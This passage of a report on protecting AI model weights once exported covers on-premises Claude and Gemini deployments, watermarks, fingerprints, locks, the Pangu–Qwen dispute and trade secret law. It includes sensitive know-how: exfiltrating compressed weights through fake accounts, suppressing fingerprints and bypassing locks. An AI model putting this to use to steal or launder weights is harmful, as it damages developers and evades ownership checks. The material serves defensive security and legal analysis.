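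Anthropic does not administer them either. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS operates the software that runs the models on Bedrock. Anthropic therefore entrusts the weights to AWS, which keeps them on machines in the customer's building. AWS already handled Claude's weights in its own data centres, so the new risk comes mainly from the building and the people who can enter it.

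Customers can choose from the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable, are available only in some places. This limits how many buildings hold Anthropic's most valuable weights, though that may not be the reason for the restriction.

In early December, the offer was new and had hardly any track record. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) listed the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software company Forlex and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among organizations "looking to bring" Claude on-premises. Wheatley wrote that Akbank was already using it for customer support and risk management, but Amazon's more cautious wording is probably more reliable. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026)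 found no stated price or date of general availability.

### Protecting the customer's data and protecting the weights

Most of Amazon's security statements are about the customer's data. The company says that Nitro v7, the newest version of the hardware and firmware that isolates workloads on its servers, provides "Zero Operator Access" to the Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs. This means that AWS, the operator, is supposed to be able to run and repair the system without its staff seeing a customer's questions, files or answers. The model's developer does not see them either, and neither company trains on them. AWS goes further on its product page, writing that Nitro is designed so that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive workloads.

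This is a real advantage for a bank or law firm. Many AI services promise not to keep customers' questions, but The Register, quoted by Cornelißen, calls this "a promise rather than a technical barrier". A customer worried that cloud employees might read its questions would be right to prefer a technical barrier.

Amazon has said much less about the weights. Its announcement states that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic", but not what those requirements are. According to the Ukrainian-language news article *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), Amazon gave Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time. Anthropic therefore probably relies on Nitro to protect its weights too. That would make technical sense, because a running model's weights are in the same machines as the customer's questions, and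 a barrier that stops an administrator from copying the questions out of memory should normally stop them from copying the weights.

But Zero Operator Access is a claim about people who control the software, and it doesn't address the need to protect the weights from whoever controls the building.

| | Customer's data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The customer | The developer |
| Who might take them | AWS's staff, the developer | The customer, its employees, an intruder in its building |
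| What those people control | Software, updates, remote management | The room, the power supply, possibly the servers themselves |
| What Amazon has stated | No operator access, no access for the developer, no training on the data | AWS meets Anthropic's requirements |
| What a tester should try | Reading a customer's questions with an operator's privileges | Opening a server and reading its memory |

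In the on-premises deployments discussed in the last section, the recipient had both the building and the administrator's password. AWS operates the AI Factory, so the customer has the building but not the password. AWS's control of the software makes even physical attacks harder, since TEE.fail required control of the operating system as well as a device attached to the memory. A customer repeating the attack would have to get past AWS's software or persuade an AWS employee to help.

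It is not known whether Nitro v7 would resist such an attack. The 2025 attacks were on Intel's and AMD's secure hardware, so they do not show that Nitro has the same weakness, but Amazon's statements do not rule it out. An attacker might also target the connections between the chips, or a storage drive that a technician has removed for repair.

Larry Carvalho, an analyst at the consultancy RobustCloud, says in TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* that "you need boots on the ground" to install and maintain hardware at customers' sites. According to Cornelißen, the customer and AWS agree on the nationality and security clearance of the operating staff. This reassures a government that doesn't want foreigners near its data, but it could increase the risk to Anthropic. If a government can insist that only its own cleared citizens maintain the machines, the people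 with the best opportunity to copy the weights are people that government can influence.

As in other confidential deployments, keeping the customer's questions private also hides distillation. Anthropic and AWS could still monitor volume, but heavy use is expected at a dedicated installation. A customer whose machines generated 10,000 tokens a second, a modest rate for a large cluster, would produce a billion tokens in about 28 hours. The US agencies that accused Chinese companies of distillation in September counted billions of tokens over roughly two years. Any defence that depends on reading the questions would have to run automatically inside the protected machines.

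Developers have to rely on contracts for protection that the hardware does not provide. AWS advertises AI Factories as giving access to leading models without separate contracts, so Anthropic may have to enforce some of its terms through AWS. Customers may still have to accept each developer's standard conditions. As with Miqu, a customer's employee who takes the weights will probably have no agreement with the developer.

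### What AWS and the developers have not disclosed

A developer deciding whether to put its own model in an AI Factory would want answers to several questions that the announcements leave open:

- What are Anthropic's security requirements, and who checked that AWS meets them?
- Are the weights encrypted in the memory of the Trainium chips and GPUs, or only on disks and connections?
- Where are the decryption keys, and do the machines erase them if somebody opens a server or cuts the connection to AWS?
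- How often does AWS inspect the machines, and can the customer's staff be alone with them?
- What happens to broken drives, and to the whole installation when the contract ends?

Cornelißen looked for an independent test of Zero Operator Access and found none, which is unsurprising because the product had been announced only the day before. Until someone outside AWS has tried to break Nitro v7, the claim depends on Amazon's own assurance.

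Companies have some reason to keep security details secret, since those details can help an attacker. But AWS could disclose much more without helping attackers. A list of the threats that Nitro v7 does not cover, like the one NVIDIA published for its own design, would show whether AWS tries to protect against a dishonest customer who physically tampers with the hardware.

OpenAI's terms are even less clear. AWS lists OpenAI's models beside Claude and states that they too run entirely within the customer's data centre. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes both companies' models as advanced frontier models, but neither it nor AWS names the OpenAI models. The names matter because OpenAI has also published the weights of some of its models, and published weights need no protection from the customer. Amazon's statement about security requirements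 mentions only Anthropic.

### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Amazon's claim to be first applies only to Claude. Google announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres on Google Distributed Cloud, an on-premises version of its cloud. It made the offering generally available that August.

Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to Google or the internet. Gemini became generally available on the air-gapped version first. Armies, intelligence services and some other government bodies want the air-gapped version because outsiders can't reach their data over a network or turn the system off. An AI Factory doesn't seem to offer the same independence. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic describes it as connected to the AWS services the customer already uses, and neither company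 describes a way to run it without a network.

Google and NVIDIA have also been more explicit about the weights. They say the confidential computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs keep the customer's questions and fine-tuning data private and prevent the customer from reading the model. This protection has the limits described in the last section.

An air gap makes some of those limits worse for the developer. The key or the key broker has to be on the site, and the developer can't remotely check that the machine is intact or withdraw access. The developer could have someone bring a new authorization before each old one expires, but would then rely on regular visits.

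| | o3 at Los Alamos | Claude in an AI Factory | Gemini on the air-gapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | The laboratory | AWS | Google or a partner, depending on the agreement |
| Link to the outside | None to the internet | Connected to AWS services | None |
| How new versions arrive | Probably by hand | When AWS releases them in its cloud regions | Someone carries them in |
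| Main protection for the weights | A guarded site and cleared staff | AWS's hardware and control of the software | Confidential computing |
| Can the developer cut off access remotely? | No | Probably, through AWS | No |

An air-gapped Gemini installation therefore resembles the one at Los Alamos, but it has better technical protection and, depending on the customer, may be at a less trustworthy site, so which customers Google accepts matters as much as which chips it uses.

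### The sellers' case and the customer's complaint

Many organizations have been unable to use the best models because laws or professional duties require them to keep their data on site. Forlex's co-chief executive, Daniel Bichuetti, told AWS that many Brazilian law firms are in this position. Amazon argues that building a suitable data centre can take years and needs specialists whom few companies employ. An AI Factory solves both problems for a customer that already has space and power.

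Anthropic has its own commercial reasons to take the risk. As Сизов points out, companies that want a model on their own hardware have increasingly turned to open models. A closed developer that refuses to export its models leaves that market to competitors. If AWS protects the weights well, Anthropic can win some of these customers without giving them a readable copy of the weights.

The main complaint from the customer's side is that the vendors keep control of machines that sit in its building. Cornelißen compares the arrangement to a cage the customer has brought into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. The vendors decide which models to offer in which countries, and the customer has no say if they change the terms, retire a model or have to obey an export ban. Both companies are also subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act, which can oblige them to hand over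 data they control. The courts would have to decide whether an order could cover data that AWS says it is technically unable to read, and neither company's announcement addresses this question.

Cornelißen reasonably concludes that an AI Factory works well for a customer worried about the vendor seeing its data, but poorly for one worried about whether it could carry on without the vendor. A customer with serious concerns about depending on the vendor needs an open model.

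Better technology will not remove this conflict. A customer that could keep running Claude whatever Anthropic decided would have a working copy beyond Anthropic's control, which is what weight protection is meant to prevent. The two sides can only divide the risk. For example, a contract could guarantee a particular model for three years, and the machines could hold an authorization that lasts 90 days without contact. The customer would then have three months to find a replacement if it were cut off, and the developer would have to accept that a customer caught cheating could keep using the model for the same period.

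Vendors can also export the software around a model without the weights. Cornelißen describes an option Anthropic introduced in November 2026 that lets a company run Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's system for building AI agents, in its own network with a model of its choice. This puts some of Anthropic's program code at risk, but none of Claude's weights.

A small company with one valuable fine-tuned model cannot station technicians in every customer's building. It can still adopt the most useful part of the arrangement by supplying a locked server that only the company can administer and giving the customer only a question-and-answer interface. This would stop the customer's ordinary administrators from copying the model, but not a customer willing to take the server apart. The company would have to update the server's software and visit when something breaks, and the customer would have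 to accept a machine in its data centre that it cannot inspect.

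## Watermarks, fingerprints and locks in the weights

An owner that cannot protect an exported model with its own staff or hardware can still alter the weights before export. How it should alter them depends on whether it wants to identify a model as its own, trace a leak to a recipient, or make copies useless to anyone without a credential.

| | Is it mine? | Who leaked it? | Does it stop use? | What the owner needs |
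|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Yes | Yes, if each copy has its own | No | The stolen files |
| Planted secret prompts | Yes | Yes, if each copy has its own | No | Only answers from the model |
| Natural fingerprint | Yes | No, all copies share it | No | Files or answers, depending on the method |
| Lock | No | No | Yes, while the software around it is intact | Control of that software |

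The watermark in the leaked Miqu model could have served either of the first two purposes.

### A mark in the weights

A watermark in the weights is a short message stored as many tiny changes to them. To store one bit, the owner picks *R* weights at random and secretly assigns each a plus or minus sign. For a 1, the owner adds a small amount γ to the weights assigned a plus and subtracts γ from those assigned a minus. For a 0, the owner does the reverse. To read the bit, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by its assigned sign and adds up the results. The changes add up to *R*γ for a 1 and −*R*γ for a 0, while the original weight values mostly cancel, leaving a random remainder of about σ√*R*, where σ is the weights' standard deviation.

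In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) change each weight by γ = 6σ/√*R*, where *R* is the number of weights that carry the same bit. Together, the changes add up to six times the typical remainder. With 10,000 weights, each one moves by only 6 percent of σ, and chance would flip the bit about once in a billion readings.

The message is 128 bits long and records when and on which server a copy was made. It could instead identify the recipient, since seven bits are enough to distinguish 128 recipients. Another 64 check bits let the owner correct a few misread bits.

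Recipients can weaken the marks by averaging their copies together. If each copy has its own secret pattern, averaging two copies halves each mark from six times the remainder to three, which the owner can still read. Averaging ten copies reduces each mark to 0.6 times the remainder, which is too weak for the owner to read. But an owner that kept the original weights can subtract them before looking for the marks, which removes most of the remainder.

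### A fingerprint made of secret prompts

If the stolen model runs on somebody else's server, the owner cannot inspect the weights and can only send it prompts. The owner therefore needs a fingerprint made of secret prompts, each paired with an answer that other models are unlikely to give, and trains the model on these pairs before export. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes one scheme that teaches the model details of nonexistent novels, such as the hero's name.

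A model can sometimes be identified without an added fingerprint, because it already behaves in ways that other models don't. In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V released it without saying that it derived from one of the MiniCPM models. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) reports that testers exposed the connection by asking for the modern characters that correspond to rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. Public scrutiny eventually led to Llama3-V's withdrawal.

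### How likely a match is by chance

Suppose the owner planted ten answers, and an unrelated model would give each of them with probability *p* = 1/100, independently of the others. The probability of eight or more matches is

Σ C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10−*k*), for *k* = 8, 9 and 10

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers match. The first term, 45 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 0.98, makes up nearly all of it, and the total is about 4 in 10¹⁵.

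The risk of a false match grows with the number of models tested. With this threshold, the chance of at least one false match is still only about 4 in 100 million after testing ten million unrelated models. But an owner that accepted three matches out of ten could expect about one false accusation for every 9,000 unrelated models it tested.

Guessable answers weaken the evidence much more. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge. If an unrelated model gives each answer with probability 1/5, the chance of eight or more matches rises to about 1 in 13,000. At 1/2, the chance is 5.5 percent, which is too high to support an accusation.

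Independence can fail too. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts. If one unrelated model in 10,000 had learned the whole list, perhaps from training on the marked model's answers, the chance of a false match would be at least 1 in 10,000, even if the calculation above gave a much smaller number. An owner should therefore measure the false-match rate on many models known to be unrelated, and use the formula only as a check.

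The other party may also suspect the owner of cheating, since with enough attempts an owner could find ten questions on which the two models happen to agree and present them as its secret list. A scheme called Chain&Hash guards against this by using a cryptographic calculation to choose the answers, so the owner cannot pick them afterwards. More simply, the owner can deposit a dated hash of the list with a third party before exporting the model.

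### A thief on the server, and three defences

Brown and colleagues were mainly interested in a theft from the owner's own server or its host's. Their thief has broken into a server that answers the public's questions and can read the weights, but cannot carry out a drive. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the thief opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers. The theft takes

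*T* = *M c* / (*E N s*) days

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of fake accounts, and *s* the share of the output that can hide data. If the owner has a probability *p* of noticing on any day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The researchers assumed a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, up to 200,000 fake accounts, *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.001. An account that receives only text gets about 240,000 bits a day. At these values, the theft takes 6,000 days and has a 0.25 percent chance of success. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83 percent. If every account also receives one picture a day, the compressed theft takes less than four days.

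Thieves can compress a model much more than its owner would, because they can recover much of the lost performance with further training. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, to 1.15 bits per weight and then trained it on a billion tokens. It scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, down from 56.5 percent. At 0.58 bits per weight, close to the 1/32 in the example, it scored 48.4 percent. RAND's advice to assume that a thief will take 4 bits per weight may therefore be too optimistic.

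A recipient with readable files doesn't need any of this. But all three defences the researchers compared change the model itself, so an owner could also consider them for an exported copy.

One defense was to train the model so that its weights were harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 percent. Another was to keep rearranging the weights on the server without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. The researchers largely undid this with singular value decomposition, the calculation that also exposed ArrowCloak's secret arrow. They got a single layer working again in tens of training steps, although rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

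They preferred the third defence, the forensic watermark, because it was reasonably robust and took only 0.1 seconds to add on one GPU. They changed the weights in a way that avoided the direction in which further training would push them. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the check bits recovered the whole message.

That is a good result for how little the watermark requires, but the test was much milder than the theft the researchers describe. Their hypothetical thief would discard most of the information in every weight, then retrain the compressed model on about 800 times as many tokens as the test used. The researchers also marked only one layer and did not test deliberate removal. The watermark does nothing to slow the theft. It ranks first because the other two defences hardly slowed it either, and because it at least helps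 the owner find out where the copy came from.

### Marking models that are already in apps

Few app developers have the expertise to watermark a model, so *THEMIS* lets the app store do it after the developer submits the app. The tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new values for some of the weights without retraining, and puts the altered model back. It worked on 327 of 403 Android apps. The others blocked repackaging or used decryption methods that the tool could not handle.

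The mark works like a set of secret prompts, but with pictures. A small pattern added to a picture makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The researchers compared 100 marked models with 100 clean ones and decided to count a model as a match if it gave the chosen answer for at least 40 percent of the patterned pictures. In their main experiments, marked models did so for more than 80 percent.

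The loss in accuracy depends on what the store knows. It was always below one percentage point when the store had plenty of suitable pictures. But one traffic-sign classifier fell from 88.1 to 75.3 percent accuracy when the store didn't even have a list of the model's possible answers, a drop few developers would accept. In a skin-cancer app, the pattern makes the model classify a melanoma as something else. The pattern is secret and unlikely to occur by accident, but a store should hesitate before putting a deliberate error into a medical product.

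The marks remained detectable in new models trained on the marked models' answers. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or pruning (removing weights), arguing that models in apps are read-only. That reason is weak because THEMIS begins by making them writable, and thieves can do much the same with the tool REOM.

### LymphNode, a lock for models on other people's machines

In *LymphNode*, Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) describe a model that gives bad answers by default. They add fixed noise, chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible, to some of its internal values. An authorized user makes invisible changes to a picture so that the output of the model's first layer contains a secret 32-bit key. If the model detects the key, it cancels the noise.

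When the noise covered 60 percent of the channels in the chosen layer, ResNet-18, an image classifier choosing among ten classes, was right 94.5 percent of the time with the credential and 13.6 percent without it. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. An ordinary picture has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (2⁻³²) chance of containing the right key, and an accidental match unlocks only one answer. The lock also hinders distillation. A copy trained on 50,000 answers reached 85 percent accuracy when the answers came from an unlocked model, but only 15 percent when they came from a locked one. The lock added about a millisecond per picture.

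These figures assume that the attacker can only submit pictures. Pei and colleagues concede that someone who can change the model's parameters could find and bypass the lock. A recipient with administrator rights could delete the step that adds the noise. In their design, the organization running the model also issues its users' keys, so it already has the credential. LymphNode can keep out a partner's unauthorized users, but an owner who distrusts the partner has to run the software where the partner cannot change it, such as in a TEE.

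When an attacker had the weights but didn't know how the lock worked, 50 rounds of fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 52 percent. The lock can also shut out legitimate users, because storing numbers with 8 bits may destroy the credential, and so can JPEG compression unless the user strengthens the credential first. Pei and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results provide little evidence about locking a language model.

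### What fine-tuning, quantization and merging do to a fingerprint

A recipient may damage a fingerprint without meaning to, but quantization is the least likely cause. *FPEdit* (2025), which plants short prompts and answers by editing selected weights, reports that nearly all of these pairs survived quantization and more than 90 percent survived the removal of 5 to 20 percent of the model's structure. The planted fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also survived quantization, and most survived fine-tuning. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models by a natural fingerprint, the way they direct attention among tokens. On a scale where 1 is the strongest match, copies quantized to 4 or 8 bits scored between 0.945 and 1 against their originals.

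The schemes differ more in how well they survive fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two passes through ordinary training data erased Chain&Hash entirely. *DNF* (2026) found the same for HashChain, apparently another name for Chain&Hash, but all the answers planted by an older scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, survived. Natural fingerprints calculated from the weights may survive best. *SELF* (2025) still recognized a copy of Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning that had badly damaged the model.

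Merging a marked model with an unmarked one can weaken the fingerprint. FPEdit's planted answers appeared less often as the unmarked model's share grew, and HashChain's had largely disappeared when that share reached about half. In KinGuard's own tests, its fingerprint stayed near 100 percent in every mixture.

Most of these figures come from researchers comparing their own scheme with rival ones, and the results do not always agree. KinGuard found Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly lost when models were merged, whereas DNF found it robust to both. The two papers used different training data and merged with different models, which may explain the disagreement. An owner should therefore test a fingerprint on its own model, with the changes it expects recipients to make.

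### A host that tries to hide the fingerprint

Somebody who knows that the model is stolen will look for the mark. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that has the weights and knows the method but not the secret prompts. The host offers the model to paying customers, so it has to keep the answers good. For nine of the schemes, the host hid between 94 and 100 percent of the fingerprints, usually while reducing the model's general performance by less than 10 percent.

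A host can suppress planted answers without knowing in advance the secret prompts that trigger them. Planted answers generally stand out because the model is unusually sure of them, and some secret prompts stand out because they look like gibberish. The host can alter these answers or refuse these prompts without customers noticing much. Other attackers modify the weights. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes MEraser, a fine-tuning method intended to remove planted triggers while keeping the model useful.

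The tenth scheme held up better because it does not depend on exact answers. It gives the model a slight preference for certain words when it discusses a particular subject, such as medicine. The host hid the preference in 65 percent of answers. In the other 35 percent, the owner's test still gave a result that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time. An unmarked model should give about one such result in 100 questions, so 35 would still be strong evidence. However, the host might work out which subject the owner is asking about and block it.

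These attacks work by controlling what the owner can see. If the thief publishes the files, as with Miqu, the owner can download the model, run it without the host's filters and examine the weights. Nasery and colleagues did not attack fingerprints read directly from weights. An owner that expects both kinds of theft should plant secret prompts for hosted copies and a weight watermark for published ones, since neither method is much use in the other case.

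### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

Natural fingerprints can also lead to accusations that nobody can quickly settle. Huawei released the weights of its language model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a public model made by Alibaba. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts, a model made of many sub-networks. HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it by "upcycling", which means copying the weights of an ordinary model into the larger design and training further.

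*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with a simple measure, the standard deviation of their attention weights. Each layer of a model has four tables of weights for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, which gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely two models' curves correlated, with 1 as a perfect correlation.

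The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also found similar curves in models of known descent, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model.

The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reported that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* adds that Huawei acknowledged using some open-source code, under the proper licences. Shared code alone would not explain similar weights, but similar designs and training methods might. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. According to zhangxinyue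 (2025), some commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations were not enough to show that two models were related.

Later tests partly support both sides. On LeaFBench, a set of models with known relationships, Zhang and Goldstein found that HonestAGI's measure was right 99.6 percent of the time. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that the measure gave high scores to models with the same base, but often failed to distinguish independently trained models from models of different sizes in the same series. HonestAGI's own figures suggest a similar problem, because correlations within the Qwen family ran as high as 0.9 and Pangu's was only slightly higher.

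The chance of a false match also grows with the number of comparisons. If a test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, comparing a model with eleven unrelated ones gives about a 10 percent chance of at least one false match. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar standard deviations, so a curve over dozens of layers contains fewer independent observations than it has points.

Zhang and Goldstein's own method, MDIR, deals with these problems more directly. Every language model has a table with a row of *d* numbers for each token. MDIR finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. For unrelated models the rotation should look random, while for a copy it should leave the columns in place or merely reorder them. If *t* measures the agreement, with *d* as a perfect score, the estimated probability of a chance match is

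*d*! · e^(−*t*²/2)

The factor *d*! is the number of possible column orders, so the formula corrects for searching through all of them. With *d* = 1,000 and an agreement of only 500, the result is still around 10⁻⁵¹⁷⁰⁰. MDIR made no errors on LeaFBench. It can also compare models with different tokenizers, such as Pangu and Qwen, by using the tokens they share. Its designers warn that some deliberate transformations of the weights might evade it.

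HonestAGI's evidence justified a closer look but did not establish that Huawei had copied Qwen. Because both companies had published their weights, outsiders could repeat the comparison with better methods. Pangu's training records would be even more informative, but only Huawei has them. In a lawsuit, a court could order Huawei to produce them.

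## What the law protects once a model has left: the B612 case and US trade secret law

A fingerprint can help an owner recognize its model in someone else's product, but only a court can make the other party stop using the model or pay. In March 2025, a Beijing court ruled on a copied model used in a phone app for a video filter that turns faces into comic characters.

### The B612 case in Beijing

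According to MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025), the filter belonged to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, which ByteDance owns. Douyin had trained the model on artists' hand-drawn comic characters, paired with matching real-life data. It launched the filter on 15 June 2020. On 4 August, 50 days later, the company Yiruike launched a very similar filter in its camera app, B612. Douyin sued Yiruike for copying the model's structure and parameters (its weights) and claimed more than 5 million yuan, about $700,000, in losses and costs.

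The Chaoyang District People's Court ruled for Douyin, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 31 March 2025. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) described it as the first Chinese judgment to hold that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests protected under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law". In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court named the case a typical case, which means it guides other Chinese courts but doesn't bind them. The court's summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, gives the amount Douyin claimed but not the amount it was awarded.

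The appeal court looked at whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how similar the two models were, and whether Yiruike could show that it had developed its own. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the models were largely identical in their architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process the picture. Two developers may well choose the same published architecture, but separately trained models would practically never end up with the same weights, because training normally starts from random values. Matching weights are therefore much stronger evidence than the statistical resemblance between Pangu and Qwen. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences, and the court found it highly probable that the company had used Douyin's model directly. A developer that keeps its training logs and intermediate versions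 could answer such an accusation more easily.

The court based its decision on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. It reasoned that Douyin had spent heavily on the model and gained users and income from it, while Yiruike had skipped the drawing and training and then competed for the same users. Douyin did not get protection under copyright law. Under Article 2, it did not have to prove that the weights had an author or were secret. A trade secret claim would have required proof of secrecy, which might have been difficult. The summary does not explain how Yiruike got the model, but a filter that works in real time may well run on the phone, where a rival could unpack it.

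The drawback of such a broad clause is its uncertain scope. Douyin and Yiruike were direct competitors with nearly identical models. A court might rule differently if the defendant were a university using a leaked model, or a company that had trained the copy so heavily that little of the original remained.

American law has no close equivalent. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a rival's fresh news, but later courts have read that decision narrowly, and federal copyright law overrides most similar claims under state law. The main alternative is trade secret law. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to it partly because they have relatively few other intellectual property protections.

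### An exported model under US trade secret law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. Suppose a manufacturer fine-tunes a public base model on 20 years of its own fault reports and sends the resulting adapter to a partner. To win a case over a stolen copy, the manufacturer would have to show four things.

The adapter must be secret, meaning that competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Giving it to someone who has no duty of confidentiality usually ends the secrecy, but giving it to a partner that has promised confidentiality does not. Because the base model is public, the manufacturer can claim only what its own training added.

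The adapter must also have economic value because it is secret. This is usually easy to show, since a rival who obtained it would save the cost of collecting the reports and training an adapter. But the value can fall quickly as newer base models make an old adapter obsolete.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret. Courts consider measures such as access controls, confidentiality agreements and encryption, and what precautions made sense given the secret's value. They do not expect perfect security. No court has adopted RAND's security levels as a legal test, but a company that had followed a published standard and kept records would have evidence to show a judge. For an exported model, the judge would also consider what the owner had required of the recipient.

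Finally, the defendant must have acquired the adapter by improper means, or used or disclosed it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else had acquired it improperly or was breaching a duty of secrecy. The statute defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching or inducing a breach of a duty of secrecy. It expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent development.

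The table applies these tests to some typical exports. The answers are estimates, because American courts have decided so little about weights.

| Exported copy | Still secret? | Reasonable measures? | Would taking it be improper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, on a partner's server, with a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the partner extracts it in breach of the agreement |
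| Readable files sent to a partner without an agreement | Doubtful | Probably not | Not by the partner, unless it owed a duty for some other reason |
| Encrypted, in a public app | Arguably | Possibly | Doubtful, unless the app's terms validly forbid extraction |
| Unencrypted, in a public app | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Leaked and copied all over the internet | Probably not any more | Depends on the precautions before the leak | Yes for the leaker, doubtful for later users |

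The closest precedent for the leaked model is *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a 2004 California appeals court decision about a program for unlocking DVDs. The court found an injunction against one man's website unjustified because the program had already spread so widely that the method behind it had probably lost its secrecy. Meta could have faced the same objection if it had sued people who downloaded LLaMA. An owner would still have a claim for damages against the original leaker, but could collect only if it could identify that person and the person could pay.

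American law can also reach some thefts by foreign recipients. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed damages for a Chinese company's sales outside the United States because the company had promoted the products at American trade shows. That case was about radio software rather than AI models, and damages may be hard to collect from a company with few American assets.

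### Reverse engineering, and what a contract can add

Reverse engineering means starting with a product and working out how it was made. A competitor that buys a machine may take it apart, and the same principle is a problem for anyone who ships a model in a phone app. Copying an unencrypted model takes hardly any engineering. Encryption makes it easier for the owner to argue that it tried to keep the model secret, but a person who extracts the model from an honestly obtained app can argue that they only examined a product in their possession. If Yiruike had taken Douyin's model that way, Douyin might have lost a trade secret case in California.

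A contract can forbid reverse engineering, and in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003) a federal appeals court enforced such a clause in a software licence. It is less clear whether breaking a standard clause in an app's terms makes the extraction "improper means" under trade secret law. If it doesn't, the owner has only a contract claim against the user who agreed to the terms. A signed agreement with one business partner protects the owner better because it can impose a duty of secrecy as well as a ban on unpacking the model.

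Distillation raises the related question of whether trade secret law protects a model when the distiller sees only the answers that the service gives its customers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares the more than $2 billion that ChatGPT-5 reportedly cost to develop with about $6 million of marginal training compute for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly distilled from ChatGPT. The comparison overstates the saving, because the first figure covers development and the second only some of the computing, but it still shows why a competitor might be tempted to distill. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a dispute about insurance quotes, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that using a program to collect an enormous number of quotes from a public website could be improper even though anybody could look up a few of them. That ruling may help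 AI companies, but they would still have to persuade a court that their models' answers, taken together, disclosed a secret.

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret much as American law does. The information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have been protected by reasonable steps. The directive also allows people to study and take apart a product that is on public sale, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty stops them. A contract with a private recipient can therefore restrict reverse engineering, although national law may limit such terms.

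The Directive may be more useful than American law for challenging products made with a stolen model. It lets courts act against "infringing goods" when the seller knew or should have known about the theft. These include goods whose design or functioning benefits significantly from a stolen secret, which could include a camera with a stolen face detector. Whether a new model distilled from a stolen one counts as "goods" is unsettled.

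### Is there copyright in weights?

Copyright protects original expression by a human author, and model weights are numbers calculated by a training program, so it may not cover them. If it did, it would help an exporter because it binds people who never agreed to any terms, including those who download a leaked model, and it survives publication.

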